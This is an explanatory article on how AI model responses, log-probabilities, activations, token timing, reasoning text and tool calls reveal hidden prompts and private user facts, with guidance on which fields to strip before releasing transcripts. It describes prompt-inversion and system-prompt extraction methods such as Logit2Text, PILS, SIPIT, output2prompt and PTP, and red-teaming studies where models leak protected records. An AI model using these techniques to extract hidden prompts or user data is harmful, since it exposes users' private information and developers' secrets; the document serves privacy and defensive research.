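# What model responses reveal about their prompts, and what that means for releasing transcripts

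## What a response can reveal about its prompt

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text, called the response. The prompt consists of the user's message, any system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the message, usually hidden from the user), and any notes the service has stored about the user from earlier conversations. A transcript records such an exchange, or a longer run in which the model works as an agent. It may also include the model's reasoning and its calls to other software.

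Researchers, auditors and regulators want transcripts because they show how people use a model and how it behaves. Transcripts are hard to share because people type medical histories, work documents and passwords into their prompts. A company may therefore settle for a response-only release, in which it deletes the prompts and shares the responses. This section describes what those responses can reveal about the deleted prompts.

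A response usually reveals something about its prompt. For example, a reader who sees a week of low-salt dinner recipes can make a fair guess about the health of the person who asked for them. A tester can measure how much better that guess is than one made without the recipes, and the measurement starts from how a model produces text.

### How the prompt shapes the response

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, put the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, at about 150,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each of them as the next token. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A response y made of T tokens, written in answer to a prompt x, therefore has the probability

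P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The prompt x sits in every factor, so every token in the response depends on all of it.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Two candidate tokens at 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same response, but commercial services still vary at that setting, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Some models no longer offer this control. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

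A single word in a prompt can affect a model's next-token probabilities well after the word appears. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 100 passages from Wikipedia, swapped one word in the first sentence of each for a synonym, and compared the probabilities before and after the swap. Further from the swapped word, the probabilities of the likely tokens could return to their earlier values, but differences persisted among the unlikely ones. A response published by a company shows only the tokens the software drew, which are mostly likely ones. A file that also included the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities behind each draw) would reveal much more about the prompt.

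Even so, sampled text alone can reveal things in the prompt that it never mentions. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in a model's system prompt, told the model to keep it secret, and asked for ten random even numbers. They scored a single list using the model's own weights and could tell which of four PINs was present, or that none was, in 77% of trials, compared with 20% for blind guessing. This only works if the response has room to vary. When they asked for integers from 1 to 10 instead, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and accuracy fell to 20%.

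Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, supply the formal version. They treat a model as a function from everything it reads to a probability distribution over responses. If that distribution is the same for every value of a secret, no attacker can learn the secret from the responses, however clever the method. If it differs, some information gets through. ("Attacker" here means anyone who tries to work out what the release withheld, including a curious reader with no ill intent.)

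### Words, meaning, facts and identity

Suppose a user writes, "I'm the only vet in a small town and my doctor wants my blood pressure down. Plan five dinners I can make after late farm calls." The model returns five low-salt recipes and a remark about eating late after farm visits. That response might leak four separate things.

A response can reveal four kinds of information about its prompt. The first is the exact wording, which companies worry about when the system prompt is a trade secret. The second is the meaning. An attacker might learn only that someone asked for quick low-salt dinners, but for many purposes a paraphrase is as good as the original. The third is a fact about the user, such as high blood pressure. Guessing such a fact from text that does not state it is called attribute inference. The fourth is the user's identity. A reader who combines the farm calls with other clues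 and a public register of vets might be able to name the user, which is called re-identification.

A response can reveal a private fact about the user that did not come from the user's message. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that hold stored notes about a person and answer routine messages on that person's behalf. In one example, the assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never uses the word "diabetes", but the travel coordinator can still infer the condition. The paper distinguishes direct leakage, where a response states the private fact, from inferential leakage, where it only contains cues. For high blood pressure, these cues include requests for less sodium, no added salt, or a kitchen that will "go light on salt". A filter that deletes the word "hypertension" from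 every response would leave all of them in place.

### Many prompts fit one response

Reconstructing a hidden prompt from a response is called prompt inversion, and it has a built-in limit. Morris and colleagues give the example of a response that reads only "Bogota". An obvious guess is that the user asked for the capital of Colombia, but the same response fits a question about the country's largest city, or about where a particular flight lands. Inversion therefore yields a set of candidates. Suhail and colleagues define that set as

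X(y) = { x ∈ V* : S(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε }

Here V* is the set of all finite token sequences, P(· | x) is the distribution of responses to the prompt x, and S compares that distribution with the observed response y. Suhail and colleagues call S a similarity measure, but the direction of the inequality means it has to behave as a distance, with smaller values for closer matches. The tolerance ε sets how close the match must be, so a larger ε admits more candidates.

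They gave their inversion model a response about how to research competitors' prices, and it proposed seven possible prompts. One was the original, word for word. Others asked about the competitors' strengths and weaknesses, or about marketing strategies to attract clients. Someone who had only the response couldn't tell which one was correct, so in that sense the wording stayed private. But all seven mention pricing strategies, so if the true prompt is among them, that person would still learn the topic.

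Some candidate prompts are also more likely than others. An attacker can use Bayes' rule to weight each one by how often people send prompts like it and how likely the model is to answer it with this response. The same calculation applies to facts about the user.

### Leakage as a gain over the prior

A response leaks information about its prompt if it helps an attacker guess better than they could have without it. The attacker's belief before seeing the response is called the prior. A correct guess alone is poor evidence of a leak. For example, an attacker who guesses that a user owns a phone will usually be right, but will have learned nothing from the response.

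Say that 5% of a service's users have high blood pressure. The model suggests low-sodium food with probability 0.6 if the user has the condition and 0.05 if not. (These numbers are illustrative.) Out of 10,000 users, 500 have high blood pressure and 300 of them get the suggestion. Of the other 9,500, 475 get it too. An attacker who sees the suggestion is therefore looking at one of 775 people, 300 of whom have the condition:

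(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.0775 ≈ 0.39

The response has raised the attacker's estimate from 5% to about 39%. Zarrabian, Ding and Sadeghi (2023), in *On the Lift, Related Privacy Measures, and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, call the ratio of the later belief to the earlier one the lift. Here the lift is about 7.7. Its base-2 logarithm is about 2.95 bits, which means the attacker's belief has doubled almost three times.

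A missing suggestion is also informative, because it lowers the estimate from 5% to about 2.2%, a lift of 0.43. Zarrabian and colleagues count both unusually low and unusually high lifts as leakage, since an attacker also learns by ruling something out.

The gain depends on where the attacker starts. If other evidence had already put this user's chance at 50%, the same suggestion would raise it to 92%. That conclusion is more damaging, but the gain is only 0.9 bits. The ratio between the two likelihoods stays fixed at 0.6 to 0.05, or 12 to 1. (Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for data releases, works by capping ratios of this kind.) The ratios also multiply, so two low-sodium suggestions to the same user would raise the estimate from 5% to about 88% if each were separate evidence. They may well not be, since a user who dislikes salty food would get both suggestions and have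 normal blood pressure. Still, a release that keeps one user's responses together gives an attacker much more evidence about that user than the same responses unlinked.

Lift is one measure among several, and the choice matters more than one might expect. Specialists in quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that measures how much a system's visible behaviour discloses about its secret inputs, have tried a number of others:

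- Mutual information averages the leak over everything the system might have returned. In the blood-pressure example it comes to 0.07 bits, because most users never get the suggestion. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) objects that an average over many uses is the wrong measure when the attacker sees only one output or a few.
- Entropy measures how unsure the attacker is. Here it rises from 0.29 to 0.96 bits, since 39% is closer to a coin toss than 5% is, and simple subtraction then gives a negative leak. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, warn against this result. They propose judging the attacker's old belief and new belief against the same baseline, the best knowledge now available. By that method the suggestion leaks about 0.76 bits.
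- Min-entropy leakage, as *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes it, is the logarithm of the factor by which the chance of one correct guess goes up. In this example it is exactly zero. "No high blood pressure" is the best single guess with or without the suggestion, and averaged over all users it is right 95% of the time either way.

That zero would not deter an insurer looking for applicants to reject. The lift for a named fact seems the most useful of these measures for deciding on a release, as long as the tester reports the prior alongside it and checks the worst-affected records as well as the average.

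In a real test nobody knows the prior, so the experimenter has to measure it. Huang and colleagues run each request twice, once with the sensitive notes in the assistant's memory and once without. A second model reads each reply and guesses the user's private attribute. They subtract the rate of correct guesses without the notes from the rate with them, and the difference is the leakage the notes caused. Because this is a difference between rates and not a ratio, it does not convert directly into bits, but it rests on the same idea. For secret numbers the baseline doesn't need to be measured, because a blind guess at one decimal digit is right one time in ten.

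### How experiments score a guess

Four scores compare a reconstructed prompt with the original. Exact match is the share of reconstructions that match the original token for token. Token F1 combines the share of the guess's tokens that appear in the original with the share of the original's tokens that appear in the guess, and is high only when both shares are high. BLEU counts short runs of consecutive words that the two texts share, so it is sensitive to word order. Cosine similarity uses a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Papers often put all four scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

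Cosine similarity needs the most care to interpret. In one comparison, Morris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few worked examples and had it guess prompts from another model's most likely next tokens. It got none exactly right, with a token F1 of about 19 and a BLEU score of about 3, but the cosine similarity was still 75. A cosine similarity of 80 may therefore be very little better than failure, and a reader can only tell by comparing it with the score of a poor guess on the same data.

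For yes-or-no facts about a person, the usual scores are the true-positive rate, which is the share of people with the attribute whom the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of people without it whom the attacker flags. Fairoze and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate and call the result the attacker's advantage, which is zero for anyone who guesses at random. In the example above, an attacker who flags every user with a low-sodium suggestion has a true-positive rate of 60%, a false-positive rate of 5% and an advantage of 0.55. Neither rate accounts for how common the condition is, so a false-positive rate of only 5% can still produce a list of 775 flagged users, 475 of whom do not have high blood pressure.

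## Listing what the release contains besides the response text

Services rarely store a response alone. For the vet who asked for five low-salt dinners, the log might also hold the log-probability of every token, the length of the prompt, the time each part of the response took, a page of reasoning in which the model restates the blood-pressure problem, and a recipe database query with a sodium limit in it. Deleting the prompt leaves all of that in the file. Anyone planning a release should therefore start by listing every field in it, including the ones that don't look like text, because some fields reveal far more than the response does.

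### Log-probabilities

A log that keeps only the drawn tokens omits the probabilities behind them, which contain much of the prompt. Morris and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a method called Logit2Text. They gave Llama-2 7B a prompt, recorded its 32,000 log-probabilities for the next token, and split that list into 42 pieces. They then fed the pieces to an inverter, a much smaller language model trained to reconstruct prompts from such lists. Its training data came from about 2.3 million instructions and the log-probabilities that followed them.

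The inverter recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word. It recovered 23% on the chat version of the same model, while an inverter that read the response text instead recovered none. The method did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. For the chat model, exact recovery fell to 8% on requests for code and 7% on a set of human-written chat prompts.

Logit2Text uses the probabilities at a single step. Some details of a prompt may only affect the response later on, so more steps should help, but storing 32,000 numbers or more for each step soon becomes impractical. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to shrink the lists without losing anything. Their method, PILS, relies on how a model computes its probabilities. The last layer produces a list h of D numbers, called the hidden state. The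 model multiplies h by a fixed set of weights wᵢ for each token i, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one:

log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Z

The rescaling term Z is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each difference is therefore a fixed linear function of h. D suitable differences give an attacker h, up to a linear transformation that is the same at every step. Since the model computes all its probabilities from h, about D + 1 log-probabilities carry as much information as the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is roughly 4,600 numbers per step instead of 100,277.

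PILS recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly with one step. An inverter trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 recovered 51% overall, 60% of requests for code, and only 13% of the human-written chat prompts. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert. With 16 steps in training and 32 in testing, exact recovery was 33%, compared with 45% for Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues suspect this is because the newer model had heavier safety and instruction training. These models are all small by current standards, and Morris and colleagues capped their inputs at 64 tokens, so the rates are a poor guide to a large commercial model with a system prompt several pages long.

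These attacks also assume far more log-probabilities than many logs keep. PILS needs log-probabilities for the same few thousand tokens at every step, and a log with only the top five doesn't contain them. An attacker with live access to the model can sometimes recover the missing values. Many services have let users add a bias that makes a chosen token more likely, and the smallest bias that makes it the model's top choice reveals its original log-probability. This works only while the hidden prompt is still in place, so it threatens the system prompt of a running product but can't help recover a user's deleted message. Having the model's weights doesn't help with a deleted message either, because computing the missing log-probabilities requires the prompt.

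### Internal activations

Activations, such as the hidden state h, are the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. A service may cache them to save computation, and researchers who study a model's internals may want to share them. They are not necessarily anonymous just because they look nothing like text.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. A function is called injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers language models of the standard design, with random starting weights and any finite amount of ordinary training.

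The proof takes two prompts and treats the distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and training doesn't move them into it. In experiments, about five billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts found no two with the same hidden state.

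Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the model's hidden states. The hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so an attacker can try tokens in the first position until the computed state matches the stored one, fix that token, and move on to the second. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × |V| attempts, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, while guessing whole prompts could take |V| to the power T. SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of the prompt. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

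Later work suggests that an attacker can also tell when the recovery has failed. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower search on GPT-2 and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. When a token was wrong, the mismatch with the stored states increased by about ten orders of magnitude, so an attacker could discard the failures without seeing the original prompts.

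Activations can reveal a prompt even to someone who has only a few of the model's layers. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, studied systems that split one model across several people's computers. Their attacker hosts a few layers and sees other users' activations pass through. With unlimited queries and some sample text, the attacker reconstructed prompts with more than 90% accuracy. With few queries and no sample text, accuracy was typically above 50%. Activations from early layers revealed more about the prompt than those from later ones.

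The theorem covers hidden states, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the full list of next-token probabilities. Neither shows that anyone can recover a prompt from the text of a response, because sampling replaces that list with a single token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible one-token responses but more than a billion two-token prompts, so many prompts must share a response. A longer response narrows the possibilities, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that only one prompt remains. Experiments are needed to measure how well an attacker can recover prompts from text alone.

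Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise", so a company that removes prompts from a release should also remove stored activations, unless it has tested a defence such as permuting them.

### Timing and length

Chat services usually send a response to the user a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides each packet's contents but not its size, which reveals the length of the tokens inside. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into sentences. They reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Their attacker can see only the encrypted traffic. Someone reading a published response already has the text, so token lengths add nothing.

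In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect a prompt's topic from the same kind of traffic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and the time between packets. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and, by their account, 50% for a random one. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98%.

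Packet sizes revealed more than timing did. For Mistral Large, sizes alone scored 100% and timing alone scored 64%. The highest score from timing alone, on any model, was about 85%. Packet sizes exist only on the network, so a release would not include them, but a log may well keep a timestamp for each token. The published response usually makes the topic obvious anyway, so timestamps are a bigger concern for records whose text the company has redacted or held back.

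Some signals never appear in logs. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed responses from processor cache activity, but the attacker must be running a program on the same machine at the same time.

Token counts remain in the release, since services often keep them for billing. McDonald and Bar Or review earlier work in which the length of a response revealed the target language of a translation, and unusually fast responses revealed that someone else had recently sent similar text, which the service had cached. A log field that counts cached tokens would record much the same information as those fast responses. Prompt length is also easy to overlook, but an attacker with seven candidate prompts about competitors' prices could use it to rule out every candidate of the wrong length.

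### Reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they respond. Overseers want this text because it may show why a model did something. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in teams of AI agents, treats each step's inputs and outputs as essential, but warns that these records, including the reasoning, can expose private information.

Models copy a lot of private data into their reasoning, even when told not to. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a synthetic user's profile and asked whether a particular detail, such as the user's age, should be shared in a given situation. They told the models to write a placeholder instead of the real value when reasoning. Across eight models, the share of reasoning texts containing private data ranged from 19% to 78%. Seven of the eight used a placeholder in about 1%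 of cases or fewer. In most of the leaks that the researchers examined by hand, the model simply recalled the detail it was asked about, for example by writing down the user's age before reasoning about whether to share it.

When Green and colleagues raised the reasoning allowance in three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of reasoning texts containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points, while the final responses became about 10 points more private. A company that checked only the responses would conclude that the longer setting was safer to publish.

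Closed models leak this way too. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, with 11 kinds of personal data in the prompt. The data reappeared in 52% of runs on average, and in 86% when the request also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the requests asked for the data outright ("List any e-mail addresses", for example), so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary reasoning contains it.

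In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) put the synthetic records of three people in a system prompt, along with a rule against disclosing one person's data to another. Even when users asked questions unrelated to personal data, the reasoning model Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced protected records in up to 32% of replies. In the main tests, where users tried to extract the records, 3% to 49% of replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the final response, depending on the model. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Some models also translated the records into English as they reasoned, so a filter that searches for the original German or French wording would miss the translations.

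Deleting the reasoning field removes most but not all of this. In Green and colleagues' tests, models continued reasoning in the final response about 6% of the time, and one model did so 26% of the time. The response can also depend on a private fact that appears only in the reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza found that when users asked Qwen3 32B whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, it refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. A refusal is therefore evidence of a diagnosis, with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, even though it contains no personal data.

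### Tool calls

An agent acts by calling other software. Each call includes the name of a tool, the arguments the model passes to it, and the result it returns. Private data can leave through the arguments even when the final response looks harmless, so *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) scores agents on what each tool received. Much of that data is unnecessary. *ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrote the arguments of 307 live calls and reduced its measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92%, while keeping every argument valid for its task.

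In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what an attacker can learn from tool calls without the conversation. They created 1,000 synthetic users with 17 attributes each and had an agent carry out tasks for them in travel, health, shopping and career learning. Four language models then guessed the attributes from the calls. The models were right 26% of the time, compared with 18% when they guessed without seeing any calls. Arguments and returned results revealed much more than the names and order of the tools. Linking one user's calls across all four areas raised the rate to 33%.

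That is a modest gain, and the attackers rarely recovered specific identifiers, getting only 35 right out of 16,000. The experiment may overstate the risk, because a language model wrote each task with access to the user's full profile, which could tie the tasks to the profiles more closely than in real life. On the other hand, the tasks left out personal identifiers, which a real user might well type in.

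Published agent runs can also expose company secrets. *RedAct* (2026) presents a method for hiding the formulas, thresholds and checks that a competitor could otherwise learn from them.

It is also hard to oversee an agent without seeing its tool calls. Suppose an agent returns the wrong customer's records. To find the fault, an engineer has to know whether the records match the customer in the request, but doesn't need to know who the customer is. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on synthetic workflows with deliberate faults. With ordinary pattern-based redaction, a diagnostic program ended up with the correct output in only 140 of 210 faulty runs, and an attacker could still single out the customer in 225 of 240 runs. When the exported record instead stated whether the returned data belonged to the customer in the request, the program ended up with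 the correct output in all 210 faulty runs and the same attacker identified nobody.

An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could still use the row counts to identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, under every form of export the researchers tried. Removing certain counts stopped the attack, and the original diagnostic program could still make its repairs.

A complete list of tool calls may still omit what an overseer needs most. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. Deleting the prompts makes this problem worse, since the authorisation is often in the prompt. A short note of what the user permitted could supply the missing information without the full prompt text.

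### Which fields to keep

The last column of this table is written for a reviewer who wants to know what a model did and why. Someone studying the model's internals would need more.

| Field | What it can reveal | Does the reviewer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full log-probabilities | The exact prompt, for about half of the prompts in the best general test on Llama 2 Chat | Rarely |
| Activations | The whole prompt, word for word, to someone with the weights | Rarely |
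| Time of each token | A weak hint of the topic, mainly useful if the response is missing | Rarely; total time is usually enough |
| Token counts | The length of the prompt, and sometimes the kind of task | Sometimes; rounded figures may do |
| Reasoning text | Private facts copied from the prompt | Often |
| Tool names and order | The kind of task | Yes |
| Tool arguments and results | Facts about the user, customers' identities and company procedures | Yes, but a pseudonym or a statement that two values match may be enough |
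| Row counts in tool results | A customer's identity, to someone who knows the customers' row counts | Sometimes, to spot missing or duplicated data |

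## Testing whether the prompt can be reconstructed from the response

Even if a company removes the log-probabilities, activations and other extra fields and releases only the text of the responses, an attacker can still try prompt inversion on that text. Published results range from almost no prompts recovered word for word to about one in five, and possibly more for very small models. The recovery rate depends heavily on how many responses to the same prompt the attacker can see, which is usually only one in an ordinary chat log.

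### How four methods work

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) built output2prompt, the oldest of the four, in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*. It is a black-box method that uses only ordinary responses. They sent 30,000 instructions to Llama-2 7B Chat, collected 64 responses to each, and trained an inverter to reconstruct each instruction from its responses. The inverter is a version of T5, a small language model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it.

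Reading 64 responses at once takes a lot of computation because an encoder normally compares every token in its input with every other. For n responses of l tokens each, the work is proportional to n²l². Zhang and colleagues had the encoder read each response separately, then passed all the results to the decoder together. This reduces the encoder's work to nl², or a sixty-fourth as much for 64 responses. This version recovered 21% of prompts exactly, compared with 25% for one that read all the responses at once. It took four hours to train on a single graphics processor.

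The 21% was measured on 1,000 unseen instructions from the same collection as the training data. Without retraining, the same inverter recovered 9% of prompts from GPT-3.5's responses and 6% from Gemma 2B's. Almost none of its reconstructions were exact on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Of the test sets, ShareGPT has the prompts most like those a chat service would hold.

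Training an inverter takes a lot of data, so Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, tried to do without it. Their method is a search. It gives GPT-3.5 five responses to the same hidden prompt and asks for five candidate prompts. It then sends each candidate back to the model and compares the new response with the five originals, using a score based on the words they share. If a candidate's response gets scores s₁ to s₅ against the originals, the candidate's own score is

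( mean(s₁, …, s₅) + max(s₁, …, s₅) ) / 2

The method takes the maximum because a good candidate may produce a response that closely matches only one of the originals. The model then describes how the new response differs from the originals and revises the candidate to reduce those differences. The method keeps the best candidates and repeats this for five rounds, which takes 230 queries for each prompt. The attacker needs no training data or weights, but needs a working copy of the target model or a similar one.

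This kind of search can use only what the responses contain. In one test, a system prompt told the model to act as an artist and reply only with pictures made of keyboard characters. All five responses were the same drawing of a cat, so the search produced a request to draw that cat and recovered none of the system prompt's instructions. Prompts containing maths problems were easier to reconstruct, because models tend to repeat the question before solving it.

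The third method, Inv²A, comes from *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and needs the target model's weights. It is based on the idea that a model that can turn prompts into responses has already learned much of what it needs to recover prompts from responses. The method keeps the target model frozen and trains a small encoder to convert a response into a list of vectors in the same format as the model's own input. The frozen model reads those vectors together with the response and writes a prompt.

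Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder learns to produce similar vectors for different responses to the same prompt, and different vectors for responses to different prompts. In the second, Ye and colleagues adjust both the encoder and a layer that connects it to the model until the frozen model writes the correct prompt. They use 15,000 training prompts from each of eight datasets, with four responses to each prompt. At test time, the attacker sees only one response.

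Anyone can run Inv²A on a model whose weights are public. Only the company can run it on a closed commercial model, unless someone steals the weights, so the attack is more useful there as a worst-case test.

PTP, the method Suhail and colleagues published in July 2026, is black-box again and also works from one response. The name stands for previous-token prediction. PTP trains a second model to predict each token from the ones after it, so that it can start from a response and write the prompt from its last token to its first:

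P(x | y) = P(xₙ | y) × P(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ, y) × … × P(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ, y)

Suhail and colleagues generated training text by having Qwen3-0.6B continue from each token in its vocabulary for 256 tokens. One pass through the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens and takes roughly an hour on one graphics processor. They reversed the order of the tokens and used them to train a new model that had the same design but random starting weights. They fine-tuned this model on 400 ShareGPT prompts joined to the target model's responses, and tested it on 100 more. The prompts were about 25 to 30 tokens long.

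### What PTP's exact-match score measures

On those 100 prompts, Suhail and colleagues report an exact-match score of 64.77 for Qwen3-0.6B Chat and 17 for Llama-2 7B Chat. The first figure is almost certainly not the percentage of prompts recovered word for word, although it looks like three times output2prompt's result from a sixty-fourth of the evidence.

A reconstruction that matches the whole prompt also has a perfect token F1, so average exact match can't be higher than average token F1 if both scores have their usual meaning. Here it is higher for both models, at 64.77 against 63.64 for Qwen and 17 against 12 for Llama-2. A yes-or-no score on 100 prompts should also be a whole number, unless someone averaged several runs, but one rival method in the same comparison scores 0.64. The paper's appendix defines exact match in the usual way but also describes a distribution of scores with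 a large cluster near 1 and a tail of lower values.

The most likely explanation is that the score is the share of tokens that match position by position. Token F1 also seems to depend on position. In the same test, output2prompt has a token F1 of 21 but a score of 70 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Those words would also count as matches for ordinary token F1, so the two numbers are hard to reconcile unless this F1 depends on position. A small shift can greatly lower a position-based score, since one extra word at the start of a reconstruction moves every later word out of place.

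A prompt recovered whole would score 100 on either definition, so PTP recovered at most 65% of prompts whole from Qwen. The true share may not be far below that, given the large cluster of scores near 1, but the paper doesn't report it. PTP is ahead of output2prompt on exact match (65 to 25) and BLEU (63 to 41), but slightly behind on ROUGE-L (67 to 70).

Another reason not to apply the Qwen figure to a commercial service is that Qwen3-0.6B is tiny, and tiny models can echo their prompts. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for steps to advertise the Semilac brand on Pinterest. The response begins "Let me know if there are any other steps I could take", as though the model were still writing the user's message. PTP recovered the request word for word, then added a question that wasn't in it. A larger model would probably have started with the advice.

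The table summarizes what each of the four methods requires. It is not a ranking, because each row comes from a different test.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Training data | Responses per prompt | Target model | Exact recovery | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | Text only | 30,000 prompts with 64 responses each | 64 | Llama-2 7B Chat | 21% | 96.7 |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | Text, and 230 queries per prompt | None | 5 | GPT-3.5 | Not reported | 90.1 or 71.2, depending on the embedding model |
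| Inv²A | The model's weights | 15,000 prompts per dataset with 4 responses each | 1 | Llama-2 7B Chat, fine-tuned | 10% | 82.1 |
| PTP | Text, and the target's tokenizer for exact recovery | Text generated by the target, then 400 real prompts | 1 | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | At most about 65% | 86.1 |

### One response or sixty-four

Ye and colleagues also retrained output2prompt on single responses and tested it in their own one-response setting. It recovered an average of 4.0% of prompts exactly across the eight datasets, compared with 21% in the original paper.

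The two tests differ in more than the number of responses. Ye and colleagues trained the inverter for one pass through the data instead of the three that Zhang and colleagues used, and on 15,000 prompts per dataset instead of 30,000. They also drew the prompts from other collections and did not limit their length, while the original test used short ones. These changes probably made recovery harder. Two other changes should have made it easier. Responses could run to 256 tokens instead of 64, and Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2 on each dataset so that its responses would follow the prompts more closely. The fall from 21% to 4% therefore only roughly indicates the effect of having one response, and nobody has isolated that effect for exact recovery.

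Inv²A did better in the same test, recovering 10.4% of prompts exactly, with a BLEU score of 42, a token F1 of 66 and a cosine similarity of 82. GPT-4o judged that 74% of its reconstructions would produce responses similar to those from the original prompts. But much of the exact-match average comes from one dataset, ArXiv Math, where Inv²A recovered 44% of prompts. On the other seven datasets it averaged 5.6%, compared with 4.6% for output2prompt, and on four of those it recovered less than 2.5%.

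The maths prompts may simply be more predictable. Two of the paper's printed maths examples open with the same stock sentence about being an AI assistant, which an inverter can learn from its training data without using the response. Output2prompt had a BLEU score of 83 on ArXiv Math but no exact matches. That looks like the same small error in every reconstruction, such as a symbol that the inverter can't write.

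The gap also narrows when the encoder is used outside its training conditions. When Ye and colleagues moved their encoder to four other open models without retraining it, exact recovery fell to between 0.9% and 6.8%. On a set of conversational prompts unlike the training data, it was between 0.8% and 6.3%.

Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they took one trained inverter and varied only the number of responses it received. With two responses, its cosine similarity was already above the 93.5 that Logit2Text, the log-probability method, had reached on the same kind of prompt. It needed 32 responses to overtake Logit2Text's BLEU score of 53. At 64 responses the BLEU score was 56.8, and at 256 it was only 57.7. So the first couple of responses reveal most of the meaning, and the wording takes many more. (An inverter trained on two responses at a time might do better with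 two than this one did.)

Li and Klabjan show why extra responses help. They asked GPT-3.5 to guess a prompt about start-up ideas from a single response. Its guess mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which were in the response but not in the prompt. With five responses, it dropped those details and added some that the user had asked for, including the number of ideas. Details that the prompt required will keep appearing across responses, while those the model happened to choose will vary.

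The likelihood ratios of separate responses multiply, as they did for the low-sodium suggestions, so many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each response favours the true wording over another by 0.1 bits on average. One response then shifts even odds to only about 1.07 to 1, but 64 responses typically shift them to about 84 to 1. However, if both wordings lead to exactly the same distribution of responses, no number of responses will separate them, which may be part of why the scores stop improving.

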